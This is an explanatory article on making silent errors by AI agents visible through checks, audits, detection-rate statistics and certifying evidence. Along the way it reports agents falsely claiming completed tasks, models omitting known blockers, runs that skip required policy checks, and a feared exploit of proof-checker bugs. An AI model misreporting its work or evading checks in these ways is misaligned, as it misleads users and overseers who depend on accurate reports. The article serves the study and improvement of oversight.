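# Designing AI agent workflows so that silent errors become visible

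## What a silent error is in an agent's work

A silent error is a wrong result, or a missing effect, that produces no signal that any person or program acts on. Computing has always had such errors, but they have become more pressing with AI agents, because an agent works through many steps with nobody watching each one, and its final report can sound just as confident when the job has gone wrong.

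An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model itself only produces text. To act on the outside world, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. A call to post a ledger entry, for example, might give the supplier, amount and date. Ordinary program code around the model, called the harness, picks out the call, runs the function and adds whatever it returns to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a closing message. It receives only the text that the tool returned and the harness passed on, not the ledger itself, so anything lost or altered on the way is missing or wrong in what the model reads.

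### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent 200 supplier invoices as PDF files in a shared folder. The agent must read each invoice, post it to the ledger (the company's book of accounts), pay it through the bank's online interface, and write a one-page summary for the finance manager. It has tools for listing the folder, extracting text from a file, looking up a supplier in the company's register, posting a ledger entry, and sending a payment. A correct run produces 200 ledger entries that match their invoices in supplier, invoice number, amount, and currency. It also produces one payment per invoice, each to the right account, and a summary whose figures agree with the ledger and the bank. A run can go wrong in many ways and still end with a message that all 200 invoices are posted and paid.

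Suppose the agent sends a payment for invoice 117 to a supplier that has just closed its bank account. The bank's server responds with HTTP 200, the code for a successful request. This code means only that the server received the request, could read it and produced a response. The bank's records show whether the money moved. Many payment services accept an instruction immediately and carry it out later, so the rejection may arrive overnight in a file that none of the agent's tools reads. Other services return code 200 with an error message in the body of the response, or with an empty list because the search term had a typo.

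The word "done" in the closing message is weaker evidence still, because a model can write it without having changed anything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer of a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani also examined published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping, where an agent finishes by writing a status of success or fail into a database. The agents that wrongly recorded success had typically read the data in the apps, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" at the end of every run they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani excluded both because a status that never varies can't show whether a task succeeded.

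### Silent errors and their neighbours

An error is silent when a result is factually wrong or doesn't meet the job's requirements, and no signal of the problem leads to any action. An error that only produces a warning in a log file nobody opens is still silent. If a call times out and the harness repeats it, the error is not silent, even if no human ever learns of it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) defines a silent failure slightly differently, as one whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. This definition suits the system Wu studied, a personal-assistant agent system with about 40 scheduled jobs, in continuous use since March 2026, because its faults usually did leave a trace somewhere. It is too narrow for agents in general. If the model reads an invoice for €1,240.00 as €12.40, posts the smaller sum and pays it, every component has worked as designed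 and there is no error signal.

A crash is the opposite of a silent error. The program stops at invoice 57 with an error message, and somebody has to deal with it. But a crash can still lead to a silent error. If the operator restarts the run from the beginning, the agent may pay the first 56 suppliers twice.

An honest failure report, such as "I paid 199 invoices; the bank rejected number 117," also leaves the work unfinished, but its reader can see what is missing and act on it. In practice, reports don't always divide clearly into honest and false. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, by their wording. In some messages the agent claimed to have completed an action; in others it admitted failure or handed the customer to a human. About a fifth of all the messages fitted both descriptions or neither.

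Hallucination usually means text from a model that has no basis in the input or in fact, and it may be visible or silent. If the model invents an invoice number and the ledger rejects it, the error is visible at once. An error can also be silent without any hallucination, as when an agent accurately copies an outdated bank account from the supplier register and pays the wrong company.

False success is a silent error in which the agent says the task is done but the recorded state shows that it is not. Advani found it in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs. Advani accepts that it could be called a hallucination about completion, but points out that the agent's own tool results and surroundings trigger it. Many silent errors are not false successes. A scheduled invoice run that never starts produces no statement at all. In the case of the outdated bank account, the register, the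 ledger and the payment record all agree, so a comparison with the recorded state does not reveal the error.

Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani discusses, use "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right final state by breaking the rules on the way, for example by skipping a required policy check. If the agent had paid a correct invoice without the second approval that company policy requires, the ledger would still look correct. Whether this is a silent error depends on whether the approval was part of the job, which is a reason to write such requirements down before the run starts.

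### Where silent errors enter

Silent errors arise in the tool, the system the tool acts on, the model, and the code that connects them.

A tool can return a result that doesn't match the agent's request without reporting an error. Suppose an agent looks up "Miller Ltd" in the supplier register. The search function finds no exact match, so it returns the nearest one, "Miller Transport Ltd", with a valid account number and a status code of 200. Nothing in the response marks it as a guess. Search tools that ignore an unrecognised filter and return every record cause the same problem on a larger scale.

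A tool can also accept a valid call without the action taking effect. Suppose an agent tries to post an invoice to an accounting period that the accountants have already closed. The ledger software saves the entry as a draft, pending approval, and returns an entry number. The number looks like proof of posting, but the draft isn't included in any balance and may go unnoticed until an audit.

The model can also make errors when it has correct information. It may mistake a total that includes sales tax for a net amount and add the tax again. It may also fail to report a problem. For example, if invoice 88 is an unreadable scan, the agent may skip it and still present the total as covering "all invoices received".

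Omissions of this second sort remain a problem in the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. On most of the other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Its summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the obstacles as "known", which means that the information needed for an honest report was available during the run but did not reach the reader.

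*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) relays similar complaints from early testers, who said the models declared tasks complete too soon, along with OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. These complaints are anecdotes, so the test results deserve more weight. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company with an invoice agent can easily do the same by telling the agent to list every file it could not read and every call that failed. But this relies on the same model whose reporting is in doubt, and a substantial reduction still leaves some omissions. The next model may not be better in this respect, since these two were worse than their predecessor despite being more capable.

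The last entry point is the surrounding code, which can hide an error from the model and everyone else. For example, a programmer may write the harness to return an empty list when a lookup fails, so that a brief network fault doesn't stop the invoice run. The model then interprets the empty list as meaning that the supplier has no earlier invoices, rules out a duplicate, and pays the invoice a second time.

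Wu describes several real cases. One function looked for a registry file in three locations, but the deployment process had put it somewhere else, so the function ran without its filter for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line. The function's tests passed throughout because the test files were laid out according to the same wrong assumption. Another program read fields from a model's output by line position, in groups of three. The model occasionally left out a line, which in that layout shifts every field after it. In another case, an error page leaked into the text a model was meant to summarise, and the model turned it into a news digest about a "platform crisis". Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

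Real incidents tend to involve more than one of these places. In the incident reports, Wu distinguishes between a trigger, the outside event that starts the trouble, an amplifier, the design flaw that spreads it, and a concealer, the missing safeguard that lets it stay hidden until a person notices. Nearly all of the 22 incidents had all three. In the invoice run, repairing only the trigger, such as the bank's unreliable server, would leave the concealer in place, so the next fault could also stay hidden.

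### Fail-fast modules and gray failure

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems made by his employer, Tandem Computers, for customers such as banks that needed uninterrupted service. After excluding early failures of new products, he attributed 42% of the remaining failures to administration (operators, configuration, maintenance), 25% to software and only 18% to hardware. Better testing would not eliminate the software failures. Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived all reviews and trials, which left several thousand bugs in Tandem's four million lines of code, so the practical question was how to run a reliable service despite them.

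Part of the answer was the fail-fast module, which either works correctly or must "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". It is programmed defensively, so it routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stops at the first discrepancy. The system can tolerate the stop because a second copy of the module is ready to take over and retry the operation. Gray conjectured that most faults that survive into production are transient and will not recur on the retry.

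According to the blog post *Background on “fail fast”* (2024), Wikipedia traces the term "fail fast" to Gray's report, though Gray cites Schlichting for the idea of a module that works properly or stops. Jim Shore later used the phrase as the title of a 2004 article. In an interview with ACM Queue, a database specialist applied the principle to systems with persistent state, meaning data that outlives the program: "don't blunder forward if you're not sure what you're doing". A ledger is such a system, so a wrong entry stays there after the agent's run has ended, and later work builds on it.

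Gray also distinguished availability, which is doing the right thing within the required time, from reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing. This distinction explains why programmers write code that swallows errors. A harness that replaces a failed lookup with an empty list keeps the invoice run available but makes it less reliable. That looks attractive because an interruption is visible the same day, while the duplicate payment surfaces weeks later, if at all. In Gray's timeline of a typical outage, an operator decides within three minutes to restart the system, and all users are working again after 90 minutes. Wu's silent incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people looking at the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures. Those figures come from a single system and exclude failures nobody had yet discovered, so the true durations may well be longer.

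A language model is not fail-fast, because it usually responds to damaged input by continuing with plausible text. Checks can make the code around it fail-fast. A check is a procedure that compares an agent's result with something else and returns pass, fail or unknown. Gray's modules checked themselves, but an agent's result has to be compared with something outside the model's own account of its work.

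External monitoring can also miss a silent error. Huang and colleagues introduced the term "gray failure" in 2017 for the problem they saw behind most cloud incidents, in which components degrade while the failure detectors show no fault. Wu's summary defines it by "differential observability", a gap between how the system behaves for the application and what the monitor registers. Wu argues that fail-plausible behaviour is worse, because an agent's invented account gives the human reader a false signal, while a gray failure only deprives the detector of one. Invoice 117 involves both. The supplier has not been paid, although the monitoring page shows 200 payment calls, all with status code 200, and the summary lists 200 paid invoices.

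## How to measure what a check catches

A check sorts results into those it flags and those it passes, and either group can contain right and wrong results. Suppose the agent posts 10 of the 200 invoices wrongly, and the company runs a check that flags 8 of those 10 but also 19 of the 190 correct ones. The four possible outcomes then have these counts:

| | Check flags it | Check passes it |
|---|---|---|
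| Result is wrong | Caught error: 8 | Missed error: 2 |
| Result is right | False alarm: 19 | Correct pass: 171 |

The 2 missed errors are the silent ones. The whole table follows from the number of results and three rates. The error rate e is the share of all results that are wrong, here 5%. The detection rate d is the share of wrong results that the check flags, here 80%. The false-alarm rate f is the share of right results that it flags, here 10%. They give the figures that people who rely on the check need:

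- Share of all results that are silently wrong after the check: e(1 − d). Here it is 2 in 200, or 1%.
- Residual error rate, the share of passed results that are wrong: e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]. Here it is 2 in 173, or about 1.2%.
- Alarm precision, the share of flagged results that are wrong: ed / [ed + (1 − e)f]. Here it is 8 in 27, or about 30%.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate for the same kind of work. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 checks in a commercial agent that builds interactive software on request. One check flagged 174 of 175 broken builds, a detection rate above 99%, but it also flagged all 175 acceptable ones. When a check flags broken and acceptable work at the same rate, work that passes is as likely to be broken as it was before the check. Nine of the 13 checks showed no clear difference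 between broken and acceptable builds.

The formulas are easier to reason with when written as odds, the ratio of wrong to right results. Before the check, the odds are e/(1 − e). A pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and an alarm multiplies them by d/f. The check determines these multipliers, and the agent and the task determine the starting odds.

A check can also return unknown, for instance because it timed out. The formulas don't include this outcome, so it needs its own count. Xu's system recorded skipped checks as passes. Some checks had to load the finished build, and the system skipped them on 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Even if perfectly written, none of these checks could have detected more than about 84% of broken builds.

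### Ten agents checking their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of these rates for agents. The researchers studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line, on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Each task has an official grader, a program that decides whether the final state of the machine meets the requirements. A benchmark normally runs the grader only at the end, when the agent may already have found and repaired an error. To measure detection, the researchers had to know whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

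They ran ten models three times on every task in the same simple harness, whose basic instructions don't tell the agent to verify its work. Three language models, including one of the ten being tested, then read each recorded run without seeing its official score. They identified the tool call that first produced a complete solution, meaning one the agent could have submitted, right or wrong. They also labelled whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result. A majority vote settled 96% of the 2,669 runs, and the model that had done best in a calibration test decided the rest. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands through the chosen tool call in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on the result. This produced a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

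In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that addition is commutative, in a language that a computer can check. It wrote a full proof, which the grader rejected on replay, but the agent never saw that grade. When it compiled the proof, it got an error message about one step. It rewrote the step, compiled again without errors and stopped. The final version passed, so this run counts as a caught error and a successful repair.

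| Measure | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its complete solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions that it flags (d) | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Right solutions that it passes | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Flagged solutions that are wrong (alarm precision) | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Passed solutions that are right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that it repairs | 49.36% | 24–76% |

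The agents almost always checked their work, and the solutions they flagged as wrong nearly always were. But the solutions they passed were right only slightly more than half the time, largely because only 32% of their first complete solutions were right. An agent that catches more of its errors can still pass a larger share of wrong solutions if it makes more errors to begin with. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, caught 70% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5 caught only half. Yet 70% of the solutions Qwen3.5-9B passed were wrong, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5, because only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first solutions were right, compared with nearly half of GPT-5.5's.

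Checking still helped. Average accuracy rose from 32% for the first complete solution to 57% at the end of the run, and agents that repaired more of the errors they detected finished with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents). Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller models on recordings in which a stronger model took over at the first complete solution, checked it and repaired it. The smaller models' success rates on the benchmark rose by between 9.7 and 16.9 percentage points.

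The detection rate is reported to two decimal places but is less precise than that. On 20 runs labelled by hand, the three labelling models agreed with the human labels 77% to 87% of the time. The 68% error rate is for the agents' first attempts, which were worse than their final output.

### The same check at a lower error rate

Few companies would use an agent that is wrong two times in three, so the following calculation, which is not a finding of the study, assumes 1,000 runs of which 10% are wrong. It applies roughly the same detection and false-alarm rates and ignores unresolved checks, which made up less than 1% of the total.

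Of the 100 wrong runs, the check catches about 61 and passes 39. Of the 900 correct runs, it flags about 88 and passes 812. Although the check is the same, alarm precision falls from about 93% in the study to about 41%, because most alarms now come from correct work. The residual error rate among passed runs is 39 in 851, or about 4.6%, which is much lower than in the study.

The assumption that d stays the same is probably too optimistic. An agent that is wrong only 10% of the time is likely to be a stronger model, and stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. In the terminal study, the four agents with the highest final accuracy caught 49% to 58% of their own errors, while the other six caught 63% to 72%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, held the checking model fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers. On mathematics problems, one checker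 rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for newer models that checked difficult proofs step by step. With d at 17% and f unchanged, the check would miss 83 errors in the 1,000 runs, and the residual error rate would be 9.3%, barely below the original 10%.

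Checks built for real use also have low precision when errors are rare. If 10% of builds in Xu's system were broken, the check that best separated broken from acceptable builds would raise true alarms on 2.7% of all builds and false alarms on 4.3%. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in papers. At a realistic rate of 2% invented entries, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool would be correct.

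When errors are rare, even a small uncertainty about f can make alarm precision hard to pin down. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found no false alarms when a model judged 100 correct runs of a simulated customer-service agent step by step. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, alarm precision could then be anywhere between 55% and 100%. A hundred correct runs are too few to decide whether such a judge should be allowed to block work.

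### When a check is worth its cost

Let c be the price of running the check on one result, r the cost of reviewing one alarm, and L the loss from one missed error. Assume that the reviewer recognises every true alarm and that somebody corrects the error before it does harm. The check is then worth adding when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs:

edL > c + r[ed + (1 − e)f]

Dividing by ed gives the smallest loss per error at which the check pays for itself:

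L > c/(ed) + r/(alarm precision)

Suppose the check costs one cent per run and a clerk's review of an alarm costs $5. In the example with 10% wrong runs, the break-even loss is about $12.30, of which the check accounts for 16 cents. If only 1% of runs are wrong, the break-even loss rises to about $85, because the clerk now reviews about 17 alarms for each real error. Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce the break-even loss much more than using a cheaper check. This calculation leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on the clerk's attention.

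Published cost figures often omit human review. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) added a final check to simulated retail customer-service runs, using the agent's own model to read the last few messages. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs and 16 of 92 right ones, for about 0.8 cents per run. On those figures alone, it pays for itself once a missed error costs more than about two cents. If a person reviews each rejected run at $5 per review, the threshold rises to about $6. The researchers note that their costs exclude human review and the value of correct results held back, and that a rejection at the end of a run may leave earlier refunds or cancellations in place. In that case, catching the error doesn't save the whole of L.

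A company that already has a check can judge a better one by how many additional errors it catches for the extra price. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the extra price must not exceed the loss per error multiplied by the number of additional errors caught.

L can also be too high for a check to be worth paying for. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that may act, pay for a check first, or decline to act at a known cost. Suppose the company can hand any invoice to a clerk for $20. If the check passes an invoice, the expected loss from letting the agent pay it is the residual error rate times L. With a residual error rate of 4.6%, this loss exceeds $20 once L is more than about $435. Above that amount, the clerk should handle the invoice whatever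 the check returns, so the money spent on the check is wasted. The higher L is, the more reliable a pass must be to justify buying the check.

### Estimating the detection rate when the true errors are unknown

In daily use, a company sees the alarms, which its reviewers sort into true and false. It doesn't see the missed errors, so it cannot calculate d from its own records. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

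One remedy is to put known errors into correct results (seeding faults) and count how many the check flags. Seeding takes little effort, gives an exact total for calculating the share caught, and shows whether the check still works at all. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) used seeding to compare two ways of testing research claims against recorded evidence. An exact checker found all 553 seeded faults, while a language model with the same evidence found 342.

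The weakness of seeding is that invented faults differ from natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 seeded ones in the same designs. A seeded bug usually changes one visible symbol, whereas the code around and including a model's own bug all looks right. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged 44 of 50 seeded cases of an agent stopping too early, but only 6 of 13 runs in which a real agent did so. *DataTrace* (2026) compared seeded faults in data pipelines with a small set of real incidents and found no fault families in common. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors with no visible symptom. A seeded test can also be circular. The faults in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) removed exactly the tool calls that the detector's rules checked for, so the paper describes its perfect scores as true "by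 construction".

Testing a check with seeded faults also requires running it on the unaltered originals as a control. Mohammadi gave a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, then seeded faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because the text it saw was identical, so its flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults.

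Replay against ground truth, the method of the terminal-agent study, uses real agent errors. It requires a trusted grader and an environment that can be restored to its state at the time of the check. A benchmark provides both, but a company may find the second harder. It can replay last year's audited invoices into a copy of its ledger, but it cannot easily recreate how the bank responded at the time. The tasks with known answers may also be easier than current ones.

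A random audit of passed results is the most direct way to measure what a check misses, because it samples the work people rely on. An auditor grades the sample carefully, and the share of wrong results estimates the residual error rate. Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the 851 passed runs in the earlier example and finds 5 wrong. That implies about 43 missed errors in all, and with 61 confirmed alarms, the detection rate is about 59%. Because the audit found only 5 errors, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for the share of wrong results is about 2% to 11%, which puts the detection rate between 39% and 77%.

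Rare errors are even harder to detect. If 1% of records are wrong, a random sample of 299 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. *Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026) calculates that if only one record in a batch of 5,000 is wrong, the same sample will miss it about 94% of the time. That single error may still be serious, such as a large payment to the wrong account.

Auditors miss errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations with the ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those, one person had overlooked a real defect. An audit therefore tends to undercount the errors a check misses, which makes the check look better than it is.

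Estimates of d and f make it possible to correct the alarm rate. If a is the share of all results that the check flags, the true error rate is (a − f)/(d − f). In the example, the check flags 14.9% of the runs, and the formula gives the true rate of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It fails when d is close to f, and it doesn't help with a check that never fires, like the gate on the ordering agent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that more automatic verdicts don't make up for a small audit, because they make the estimate of a more precise, but the uncertainty in d and f shrinks only when people grade more results.

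## Tasks that are cheap to check and tasks that are only cheap to do

The break-even condition takes the price of a check as given, but that price varies enormously from task to task. A program can confirm a finished Sudoku in microseconds, while a lawyer who wants to know whether a memo overlooks a relevant judgment may have to repeat the research. The checking cost ratio makes such tasks comparable. It is the cost of checking a result to a stated detection rate, V(d), divided by the cost of producing the result, P:

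k(d) = V(d)/P

The detection rate belongs in the definition because a partial check is nearly always quick. Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to post an invoice by hand. A program can count the agent's ledger entries almost instantly, but the count reveals only missing or extra entries. Comparing the amount and account number with the PDF takes the clerk a minute, a ratio of 0.25. Comparing every field and searching the ledger for duplicates takes about four minutes, a ratio of about 1.

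When deciding whether to delegate work to an agent, P, the cost of production, should be what the job costs without the agent. If P were the agent's own cost, such as three cents to post an invoice, almost any human check would look expensive beside it. Where nobody could do the job unaided, P has to be the agent's own cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automation as falling with computing power, while slow feedback and scarce expertise push up the cost of verification. It predicts that for some tasks, checking will still be possible but no longer worth paying for, and companies will deploy the agents unchecked.

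A hard task can still have a low ratio of checking effort to solving effort. Sudoku, for example, takes effort to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is easy, but its ratio is high because the obvious way to check the sum is to add them again. Zhou and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems mainly made checking models worse at recognising correct answers, with no consistent effect on how well they rejected wrong ones. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In the hardest group, 39% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the model's own solution.

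Complexity theory also distinguishes finding a solution from verifying one, but it concerns how the number of computing steps grows with the size of a problem. For problems in the class NP, a computer can verify a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. P versus NP is the open question of whether it can always find a solution that efficiently. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, any verifier can also generate solutions by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between finding and verifying is the work of searching. The checking cost ratio instead describes one task, one checker and one set of tools, and a better tool can lower it. It also applies to essays and plans, for which no exact test of a solution exists.

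### Wei's argument and its critics

AI researcher Jason Wei makes the best-known case for the importance of easy checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts from the premise that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei grants that other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to verify as to solve, and that some are harder to verify. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years.

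Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a thorough set of test cases lets people check code without reading it. Wei then connects checking with reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, because anyone who can verify solutions can supply the reward. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

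Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But as Wei acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to grade rarely become popular, so this evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Wei's conclusion also concerns training, where noisy scores are still useful when averaged over thousands of attempts, whereas a company that relies on one particular payment needs the check on that payment to be correct.

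Measurements support the first premise for some kinds of work. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a model used about 75 tool calls to find an answer on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts on the web, and 18 to verify one. The number of calls doesn't show what share of wrong answers the verification caught. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking helped models more on Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual recall, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

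Critics object that many tasks have no agreed specification. In the Instagram example, a layperson can see that photos load, but finding out whether strangers can read private messages may take a full security audit. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) had already made this point about household goods, arguing that close research reveals flaws worth paying to avoid in most of them, which buyers miss because they don't know what to look for.

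Omissions are a separate problem because the checker has nothing to inspect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a browsing agent to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts ended with a wrong list, usually because the agent had not scrolled through the examples in the appetizer section. A user can confirm each listed recipe with a click but must browse the site to find a missing one.

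An easy check may also test only a proxy for correctness. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts web search among the easily verified tasks because a click shows whether a link is real. But a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, just as a program can pass its tests and miss the real requirement. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. This argument is based on experience, not measurement, but Wei concedes much the same for some data-processing programs.

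### Five hard cases

Most jobs combine parts that differ widely in their ratio of checking cost to production cost. A sum is an exception, since checking it means adding the figures again, which makes the ratio about 1. That does no harm when a program can do both additions for a fraction of a cent. A high ratio matters only when production is also expensive.

When a database migration moves records to a new structure, a program can easily confirm that every row arrived. Suppose an empty end date meant "contract still running" in the old system and means "date unknown" in the new one. Every row arrives and every value matches, but the renewal reminders stop. To find the error, someone who knows the old system must review its rules field by field, or run both systems side by side for a billing cycle. Either can take more work than writing the migration script.

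Each citation in a literature review is quick to check, but fully checking that the review is complete requires another search. Before the agent starts, an expert can list ten papers that belong in the review, then use them to roughly estimate its completeness. If the agent finds only seven, it has probably missed other papers too. The estimate will tend to be too high, because the papers an expert remembers are often the easiest to find.

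Omissions are also hard to catch in a legal memo, and so are errors of judgment. An assistant can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match. But a lawyer has to decide whether the memo leaves out an unfavourable precedent or applies the right rule to the client's facts, and that may take most of the time needed to write the memo.

Spending more on review may not catch more errors in a strategic recommendation, such as whether to enter a new market. The outcome is known only years later, and one outcome isn't enough to tell bad advice from bad luck. A reviewer can check the market figures, the arithmetic and the stated assumptions, but the accurate verdict on the recommendation itself is "unknown".

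### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The other extreme is a proof that almost nobody could read but computers could check within hours. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it over several months with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

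A Lean proof contains every inference, so checking it doesn't require searching for ideas. A program called the kernel checks each inference against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran two independently written kernels on the exported proof. One took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the other took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Older versions of two checkers declined the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. Sutherland recorded this as "not a rejection", which distinguishes an unknown result from a failure.

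The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accept the proof.

Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, but had not seen any agent do so unasked. The faster of Sutherland's two kernels was Breitner's con-leche, which comes with a proof that it accepts no false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. The remaining risk lies mainly in the software that compiles and runs it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator de Moura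 (2026) explains that Lean therefore also includes a version translated into another programming language, which is unlikely to share the same fault.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement fits on one line: every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

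Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that is true but weaker than intended. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The statement in a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

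Checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain it either. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, yet it includes thirteen steps without written proofs.

### Making the agent deliver evidence

Lean proofs are easy to check because the prover does extra work for the checker's benefit. Computer scientists have long used the same principle in ordinary software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes algorithms that return each output with a witness, an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted the output. A conventional program takes an input x and returns y, which the user has to trust. A certifying program also returns a witness w, and a separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is right for x.

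Mehlhorn, in lecture slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, gives the example of colouring a network with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Seating guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they have quarrelled with is the same problem. A conventional program only answers yes or no, while a certifying program also gives evidence for its answer. It supports a yes with a seating plan, which the checker tests against each quarrel, and a no with a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests would have to alternate between tables around the ring, but because their number is odd, the last would share a table with the first, with whom they have also quarrelled.

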